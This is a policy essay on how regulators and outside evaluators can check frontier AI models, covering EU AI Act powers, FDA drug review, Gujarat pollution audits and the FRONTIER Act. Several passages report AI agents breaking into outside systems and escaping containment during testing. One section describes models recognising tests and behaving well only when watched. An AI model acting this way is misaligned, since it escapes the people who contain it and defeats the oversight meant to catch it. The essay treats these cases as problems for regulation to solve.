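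The obvious drawback is that consensus standards are slow to write. When the Commission requested its AI standards in 2023, nobody was testing agents like those that broke into Hugging Face three years later. A harmonised standard for frontier models that took as long to write would give a presumption of conformity to developers who tested for outdated risks. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving standards an expiry date or letting the regulator suspend the presumption when new evidence appears.

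Committees also tend to settle on standards low enough for nearly all their members to accept. If ten developers test their models for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 days, and each will accept any minimum it already meets, requiring all ten to agree will produce a minimum of two days. Requiring eight to agree will raise it to four days, and requiring only six will raise it to six. The rule for what counts as consensus therefore matters as much as the members' knowledge. Real committees don't always set standards this low, because members sometimes persuade one another, and a company with strict practices may want a strict standard that burdens its rivals. But since most members of the EU's AI committee come from companies and consultancies, it is likely to favour lower standards.

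When a committee can't agree on any method, the consequences for developers depend on the law. In the EU, a developer without a standard to follow must still prove that it meets the Act, so disagreement among experts makes its task harder. In California, the same disagreement leaves the developer with no consensus practice to describe and no other test to pass. A legislature that expects experts to disagree about the worst risks should prefer the European default, unless it thinks holding back useful models would do more harm.

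### The running example under each law

Suppose first that the developer in the running example has signed the EU's Code. The Code calls for testing that matches realistic attackers, so if the two employees are right about the missing tools, the developer may have breached a commitment. The developer might reply that most of its competitors test in the same way. That would show that its testing follows best practice, but not that it is state of the art. To settle the dispute, the AI Office would have to find out which tools were available and whether they would have changed the results. Officials would therefore have to judge the evidence themselves, even though the law starts by relying on the field.

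If a harmonised standard instead required two weeks of testing without mentioning tools, a developer that tested for two weeks would have the presumption of conformity. The employees' letter would then help only if it led officials to evidence that the testing failed to meet the Act itself. The same would be true of the outside researcher's complaint if the attack methods the developer left out had appeared after the committee finished the standard. Both complaints might persuade the committee to improve the next edition, but the model would have gone on sale long before then.

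In California, the employees' strongest case is that the developer broke a promise in its framework, so their case depends on how the framework is worded. A developer that promises to give testers the tools an expert attacker would use risks a penalty if it doesn't, while one that promises only to "take account of industry best practices" leaves employees very little to report. A developer that writes a detailed framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague one. California could correct this by requiring every framework to specify a minimum set of details, such as the length of each test, the tools supplied and the result that would stop a release.

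## Regulators that examine the evidence themselves

A law can require a developer to list its tests, but someone has to judge the results. Under direct assessment, the regulator's own staff judge them. Drug regulators have done this longer than almost anyone else, so their record is the best guide to what an AI regulator could expect.

### How the FDA reviews a drug

In the United States, no company may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Congress began requiring evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and in Britain in 1958. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking the manufacturer for more, so the FDA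 never approved it as a sedative. If she had deferred to the many doctors abroad who prescribed it, she would have approved it.

A modern review works roughly like this:

1. Before testing a drug on people in the United States, the company files its plans with the FDA. The agency therefore knows which trials to expect results from.
2. When the company applies for approval, it submits the data on each patient in a standard electronic format.
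3. FDA statisticians rerun the company's main analysis, then change its assumptions to see whether the result survives.
4. FDA doctors read the records of deaths and serious side effects, and inspectors visit some of the hospitals to compare the data with the original notes.
5. If the agency approves the drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports, including their disagreements.

The third step depends on having data for individual patients. Suppose 100 people take a drug and 100 take a placebo. Twenty of those on the drug stop because of side effects, and 60 of the other 80 improve. In the placebo group, everyone finishes and 55 improve. A company that counts only the people who finished can report that 75 per cent improved on the drug and 55 per cent on the placebo. A reviewer who counts the 20 dropouts as failures gets 60 per cent against 55, which is hardly a difference. Someone who had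 only the company's summary might never learn that the dropouts had been left out.

An ordinary review of a new drug takes about a year. Companies pay more than $4 million for a full application, and these fees fund much of the agency's work, so a regulator that does its own analysis can still depend on the industry's money.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, has traditionally relied more on the applicant's analyses. Its experts work mainly from summaries and study reports, in a format they can't break down or reanalyse, according to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. *Clinical trials raw data pilot*, by Rueckbeil (2024) of the EMA, explains that they may ask for patient-level data but don't receive it by default. In September 2022 the agency began a pilot to analyse such data itself in about ten applications over two to three years.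 It later extended the pilot "until further notice", according to Pink Sheet's *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews*. By June 2025 it was preparing for possible routine use, according to EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025), and its data steering group has since called the pilot a success. The European Commission's proposed reform of drug law would have companies submit the data with every initial application. Europe is therefore moving towards the American method.

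### What the journals left out

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues studied 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), they compared the FDA's reading of each trial with what doctors could find in journals.

| FDA's reading of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
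|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published antidepressant trial would have seen 48 successes out of 51, or 94 per cent. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51 per cent. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the FDA's data gave smaller effects than the published data for every drug, by between 10 and 41 per cent. The missing trials misled doctors about how well the drugs worked, but all 12 drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, and the agency had approved them knowing about the failures.

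Psychiatrists who had read all the journals would have agreed, honestly and almost unanimously, on an exaggerated view, and asking more of them would not have helped. The FDA's reviewers were not necessarily better scientists, but they had a list of the trials because companies had to register them with the agency before anyone knew the results.

The agency's knowledge didn't reach the doctors, though, because it was in technical documents that few of them read. Turner's team had to obtain some of these through freedom-of-information requests. A regulator that examines the evidence but doesn't publicize its findings may make good decisions while everyone else keeps relying on the distorted record.

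Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged half of the 30 trials positive, about the same share as before. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effects roughly halved. In 2007 Congress had required companies to register most trials publicly and post the results, which may explain part of the improvement. Four drugs are too few to be sure. The other eight negative trials were still missing or misreported, so the regulator's files remained the better source.

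### Aducanumab

Having all the data doesn't guarantee a good decision. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo. In the other trial, which had the same design, patients on the high dose had declined slightly faster than those on a placebo.

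The FDA's clinical reviewers found the successful trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer didn't. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside advisers whether they could treat that trial as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June, because it clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had told the advisers that it was not using plaque in this way, so they never voted on that argument. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

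The outcome was poor for nearly everyone. Biogen first charged $56,000 a year for the drug. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only for patients in clinical trials. About 40 per cent of patients on the high dose in the original trials had shown swelling or bleeding on brain scans, mostly without serious symptoms. A congressional investigation in 2022 described the approval process as "rife with irregularities", including FDA staff working unusually closely with Biogen on the document that went to the advisers. In 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The company said it had other priorities and denied that safety or effectiveness was the reason.

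The FDA's theory may have been partly right. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27 per cent in a large trial published in 2022, though many doctors doubt that patients would notice such a small difference. But that doesn't show that aducanumab worked, and the FDA had approved it without knowing whether it did.

The EMA refused to approve aducanumab in 2021, although it traditionally reanalyzes data less than the FDA does. Both agencies knew the trials conflicted, but they differed about how much proof a drug needs before it goes on sale. More analysis of the same data would not have settled the disagreement.

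Aducanumab was also an unusual case. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the FDA's decisions with its advisers' votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from their advice about 22 per cent of the time. It was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases, so it was more lenient in only about one case in 18 overall. An AI regulator could track how often it overrules its experts and in which direction, because one that does so mostly in favour of developers probably has a problem.

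### The vaccine committee

The FDA overruled its advisers on aducanumab but left them in their posts, so the public could see the disagreement. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went further and dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or vaccine policy.

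Kennedy said that the committee suffered from persistent conflicts of interest and had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine". He argued that a clean sweep would restore public trust. He also objected that the Biden administration had appointed all the members, 13 of them in 2024, and that the new administration therefore could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

The concern about conflicts had some basis, since about 43 per cent of the committee's members reported one in 2000. But by 2024 the figure had fallen to about 5 per cent, according to Genevieve Kanter and colleagues, who published the numbers two months after the dismissals. Kennedy also cited a government audit that found omissions on 97 per cent of advisers' disclosure forms, but the audit covered several committees in 2007, and many of the omissions were clerical. The former members replied that dismissing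 everyone at once had destroyed the committee's accumulated knowledge. Critics pointed out that two of the replacements had worked as experts for people suing the vaccine maker Merck.

At its first meeting, the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative still used in a small share of doses. Before the vote, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down a review by its own staff that had found no evidence linking thimerosal to developmental disorders.

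Replacing an expert committee is harder for the public to notice than overruling it, because a minister who overrules the committee has to explain why, while one who replaces it can claim the new committee's support for the next decision. The power to judge independently is therefore safer when a regulator must publish its staff's findings, give written reasons for departing from expert advice, and leave the experts in place until their terms end. These rules would also have forced the FDA to present its argument about plaque to its advisers before approving aducanumab.

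### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of direct assessment of any AI regulator. The Lawfare article *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's three main powers, which are designed to escalate from requesting information to evaluating a model to asking for changes. The Commission can add fines and emergency measures. The three main powers and the fines have applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The rules on emergency measures came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

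| Step | When it is available | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | It needs the information to supervise a developer | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts |
| Emergency measure | Urgent risk of serious damage, and evidence that on first view shows a breach of the Act | Keep the model off the market |
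| Corrective measure | Necessary and appropriate; to require risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | The developer has had a chance to answer preliminary findings | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer must not give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and can be fined just for refusing to answer a request, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in yearly sales would be €600 million.

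*Article 92* of the AI Act, which covers evaluations, requires the AI Office to consult the member states' AI Board before testing a model. The European Commission set out the details in July in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) and the computers that run it. Its testers can have every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers tried, so that the developer can't learn the test and train the next model to pass it.

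On paper, this is far better access than most outside testers get. But the FDA keeps a drug off the market until the company has shown that it is safe and effective, whereas a developer can release a model in the EU without anyone's approval. The Commission has to find grounds to intervene, and if it doesn't have evaluators free to look for them, the model stays on sale.

It is less clear whether officials can question a developer's staff. McNeil reported for the Associated Press in July that the Commission reserves the right to interview them during investigations (*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). But the law firm Orrick (2024) read the Act as giving the Commission no direct power to interview staff or carry out inspections, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices products on sale. Both could be right, because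 the AI Office now has that role for systems that a company builds on its own model. The two employees in the running example could still volunteer what they know through the Commission's whistleblower channel.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Act's scientific panel, made up of sixty outside experts, supports the AI Office. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Most of them work at universities. No country can have more than three members, and nobody can serve if they work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel isn't independent of the other expert bodies, though. Its members include Bengio, who helps lead two of them, and Brundage, who helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

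The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, which it can send to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the Act's riskiest category. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure:

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it. With 60 members, that means 31.
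3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it gets an answer.
4. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

A minority therefore can't trigger an alert, but three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing, and a third of the members (20) can authorise a colleague to request information from a developer. The AI Office can refuse that request, but it has to give reasons. Oddly, the regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, even though an alert has the support of more experts.

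Suppose that 24 of the 60 members find the two employees' letter alarming. They could ask for the developer's test records but not issue an alert. If the Office agreed to the request, only the member in charge of the task and up to two colleagues would see the records. The other 57 would have to vote on an alert without seeing them. If they trusted those three colleagues, 31 votes for an alert would carry little more weight than the opinion of three people. A few cautious members could also block a warning that the three wanted to issue.

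The Commission chose a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for a company. That concern would be reasonable for a ban, but it is weak for an alert, which only obliges officials to look at the matter for two weeks, so a false alarm does little harm. A threshold of one-third would let a substantial minority raise an alert, and the AI Office would still decide what to do. The current rule does less damage than it might, since the Office can open an evaluation without an alert, and a worried member can try to persuade its staff informally.

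### The first investigation

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco in May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its models, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic a spokesman reported only "good exchanges".

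The Commission first used its new powers later that August, when it sent leading developers questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had entered three other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

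The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the incidents and then contributed questions to the requests. The questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This was probably a good use of the panel, because experts can tell officials which questions a company would find hardest to evade, and they don't need 31 votes to suggest a question.

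Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. At that stage, the EU was judging these incidents by what the companies wrote about them. Its evaluators could in principle have asked for the models and tried to reproduce the escapes.

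The investigations may also fail on a legal point. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk properly. If the lawyers are right, the EU will have very weak powers over models still inside the company, despite its strong powers over models on the market.

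### Testing by permission

The British and American institutes have done more hands-on testing than the AI Office, although they have no power to require it. By the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December stated that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the work was getting harder. An expert needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A regulator could use such results directly, because they measure how much effort an attacker would need.

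Voluntary testing can also lead to quick fixes. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. Companies may be more open with testers who can't fine them, whereas they have reason to have lawyers review every answer they give the AI Office.

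But the institutes can't compel a company to provide a model, leave enough time for testing, fix the problems the institutes find or delay a release. For some models they publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means a good result, a bad one or no test. CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether by November 2026. Turner's study is a reason to worry about these gaps, because if institutes publish mainly the results that companies are happy to make public, the public record will make the models look better than they are.

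Regulators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download them. CAISI did this in September 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The US government regards DeepSeek as a rival and so had a political interest in an unfavourable result, which is a good reason for another institute to repeat the tests.

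### Staff, pay and time

Published counts of the EU's staff differ. The Next Web's figure of 36 covers the model evaluation unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Associated Press reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people. These figures may count different units at different times, so they shouldn't be added together. Even the whole Office has fewer staff than the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues thought such a job might need.

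Suppose the 36 evaluators each work 44 weeks a year and spend half of that time on testing, which gives the unit 792 person-weeks. If a thorough evaluation takes six people six weeks, the unit can do 22 a year. Ten developers that each release a major version every two months would produce 60 versions a year, so the unit could test about a third of them. It might do best to pick models with new kinds of ability and those that employees have warned about, plus a few at random so that no developer could be sure of avoiding a test.

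Hiring is difficult. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in the newsletter Transformer, blamed low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states, though it predates the 2026 staff counts and the Office has grown since. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but far below what a frontier developer pays its best researchers. A regulator that can't match those salaries can offer other attractions, such as access to every company's models, but it will still lose people to the companies it supervises and should expect some of its testers to be thinking about their next job.

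Time may be an even tighter limit. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The FDA can take a year because the drug stays off the market and doesn't change during the review. If an AI regulator took a year, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the review was finished.

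### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug in a trial, a frontier model can often tell when it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at recognizing tests.

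Suppose a model does something dangerous in 20 per cent of real tasks, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does nine times out of ten. It will then misbehave in only 2 per cent of test runs. If it recognised no tests, 20 runs would give a 99 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.8²⁰). When it recognises nine in ten, the chance is 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰), and the regulator would need about 228 runs to reach 99 per cent. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the behaviour.

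This weakens the main argument for direct assessment, that a regulator can trust what its own staff have seen. It also gives the regulator a reason to use its access to a model's internals. Testers with that access can look for signs that the model has recognised a test and try to suppress them. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests when it was less able to recognise them. Testers who can only send prompts can't do this, and neither can a panel that reads reports. But the method is new, and the people who understand it best mostly work for developers.

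### The running example under direct assessment

Suppose the two employees send their letter to the AI Office through its whistleblower channel. The Office requests and receives the developer's records of all 40 tests, and finds that none of the tests used the tools the employees say were missing. The records can't show what the model would have done with those tools, so the Office has grounds for an evaluation. It consults the AI Board and demands access to the model with its safeguards off.

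The testers then run the tests that the developer didn't. One team gives the model the missing tools and sees whether it can produce a workable attack plan. Another turns the safeguards back on and tries the attack methods that the outside researcher listed. The Office then has its own results, so nobody has to decide whether the employees or the developer's testers are more trustworthy.

Suppose officials had estimated a 20 per cent chance that the model could seriously help an attacker. If their test detects such an ability 80 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent (0.04/0.84). The developer would then have been right about the model, although the employees were right about the testing. If the testers do get a workable plan, and the safeguards also fail, the Office has the serious and substantiated concern it needs in order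 to require changes, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model.

All this might take three months, and the model would probably be on sale for most of that time. The Commission could order an emergency measure sooner only if the first records already suggested a breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. Weak testing may well be a breach, but it isn't evidence of urgent danger, so the employees' letter probably wouldn't be enough. Under *Article 93* of the Act, on corrective measures, the Commission could also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model without waiting for an evaluation, but it would have to argue that the missing tests alone made this "necessary and appropriate". The developer might also release a new version before the evaluators finished, and the evaluators would then have to work out which of their findings still applied.

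In Britain or the United States, the institutes could run the same tests only if the developer agreed. A developer that was confident in its model would have good reason to agree, but one that shared its employees' doubts could refuse and still sell the model without the tests.

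## Outside evaluators between developer and regulator

A legislature can ensure that such tests happen without hiring hundreds of government testers. It can require developers to admit an outside evaluator and have the regulator act on the evaluator's report. According to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of this kind. The regulator then doesn't need to know how to attack a model, but it must know which evaluators to believe. That depends on who may evaluate, who chooses and pays them, what they can see, who reads their reports first, and what happens after a bad report.

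### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies choose and pay their own accountants and credit rating agencies, and most proposals for AI would let developers do the same with evaluators. The best evidence of how this arrangement affects the findings comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required its most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them every year to the state's pollution regulator.

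The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, starting in 2009:

1. Each plant got an auditor at random and could not choose another.
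2. A central fund paid all auditors the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Engineers from technical colleges went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements. The economists called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many reported readings were just below the limit. A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant complied. If every violation the auditors reported was real, then 93 plants in every 100 got a clean report and 52 of those were over the limit. That is 56 per cent, only slightly lower than the 59 per cent for all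 these plants.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants they were assigned than for the plants that hired them. This means the false reports in Gujarat were mostly due to how auditors were hired rather than to the auditors themselves.

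The plants also cut their emissions, on average by about a fifth of the typical spread between plants (0.21 standard deviations). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator seldom punished other plants, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. In a related experiment published in 2018, the same economists arranged many extra government inspections of randomly chosen plants. The inspectors found more violations, but pollution hardly fell, because most of these violations were too small for the regulator to penalise.

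Plants in the 2013 study got the new rules as a package, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from better pay or the back-checks.

### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator probably has even more reason to please its client than a pollution auditor does. Gujarat has thousands of factories, but only about ten companies in the world build frontier models. An evaluator that loses one as a client also loses a large part of its market and the early access that keeps its testers' skills up to date.

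AI evaluations would be easier to back-check than emissions audits in one way, because a regulator can make a developer store an exact copy of the model that the evaluator tested and have someone else test it months later. Emissions change from day to day, so an auditor can blame a bad back-check on the weather or a new batch of coal. Two evaluations of the same model may still differ because the second team was better at drawing out its abilities, even if the first team was honest. Testing evaluators on models with planted abilities would help a regulator tell a lack of skill from dishonesty.

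Random assignment would be harder. An evaluator that is good at testing for cyberattack risks may know nothing about biological viruses, so the regulator would have to draw from a separate list for each kind of danger, and some lists might have only one or two names. Random assignment also wouldn't reduce correlated error. If every evaluator on a list runs the same quick automated tests, they will tend to miss the same problems, whichever one the regulator draws.

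The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a numerical limit for particulates and an accepted way to measure them. Even an honest AI evaluator may not know what to measure or what limit to set.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

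The bill would require two kinds of audit. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor, who needs no licence, to check every year whether it had followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. This evaluator would judge whether the framework itself was good, which is a much harder question. It would also cover models that the company uses only internally, the ones that worried the employees who spoke to Axios.

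A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. Applicants would have to submit a plan of their tests and metrics, explain how they would keep these up to date, and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or let its methods become obsolete. An evaluator would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This last rule would give evaluators a strong reason to report problems.

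The developer chooses the evaluator, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bans financial interests between auditor and developer and payment that depends on the result. For licensed evaluators, it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. A developer can still drop an evaluator after a harsh report, and the risk of being dropped was the auditors' main reason to be lenient in Gujarat.

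Other parts of the bill are much better than what evaluators have now:

- The developer must give the evaluator timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose reasonable security rules, but the evaluator must describe any serious limit on access in its report.
- The evaluator reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't ask for changes before the government sees it.
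- If new information makes an earlier clean finding invalid, the evaluator has seven days to report this.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an evaluator's findings. This is a back-check, but it is optional, and in Gujarat the auditors knew that some of their readings would certainly be checked.

After a bad report, the developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it will do, and the evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to answer. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommended fix, and leaves the rules on when a fix is compulsory to be set by later regulations. If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model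 for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The bill's definition of "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation is a mistake. Evaluators would judge whether a developer has reached these levels, which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A testing firm would therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two honest evaluators with identical test results could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire the one willing to accept more risk. It would be better for evaluators to report what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and for the Under Secretary to decide what is acceptable.

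The bill also protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits. If a model they have assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue only over death or serious injury, and only if they have clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few insurers would cover a small organisation against a billion-dollar claim, so without some protection there might be no evaluators. But this protection removes the threat of being sued for negligence, which inspectors face elsewhere. For example, French courts held the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland liable to women with faulty breast implants because it had been negligent in checking the manufacturer.

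### Anthropic's draft

The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, also mandates outside evaluators but requires much less of them. The table compares both with the Gujarat reform.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Gujarat reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Holders of a government licence | Anyone who registers and self-certifies | Auditors approved by the regulator |
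| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Random draw |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer, but not by result | Central fund, fixed fee |
| Who checks the evaluator | Under Secretary, who can order a repeat and revoke the licence | No standards or licensing | Engineers who repeat a random sample |
| Who can stop the activity | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | The regulator |

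Under the draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Hashim points out that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would "inevitably compete" to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, objected that a bill that overrides state laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

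Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, but did not promise to accept licensing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone. Hashim called the draft weak but thought its provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research improved on FRONTIER's.

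By contrast, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported the independent audits in FRONTIER in September. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill. A company can also support audits because it expects to pass them, or because it prefers one federal law to fifty state laws.

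### California's laws and the Assure Act

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. The register will come with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be setting its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

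In December, California lawmakers proposed the Assure Act, which would put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. The bill would let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report that AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) summarises.

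An auditor who works inside the company could notice things that a visitor misses, such as a test that someone requested and a manager refused. American bank regulators have kept permanent teams of examiners inside the largest banks for decades. But people who share a building with a company for years can start to think like its employees. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had deferred too much to the banks. Rotating the auditors every few years would help reduce this risk.

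Even if California passes the Assure Act, it may never take effect, because FRONTIER would override state auditing rules of this kind.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

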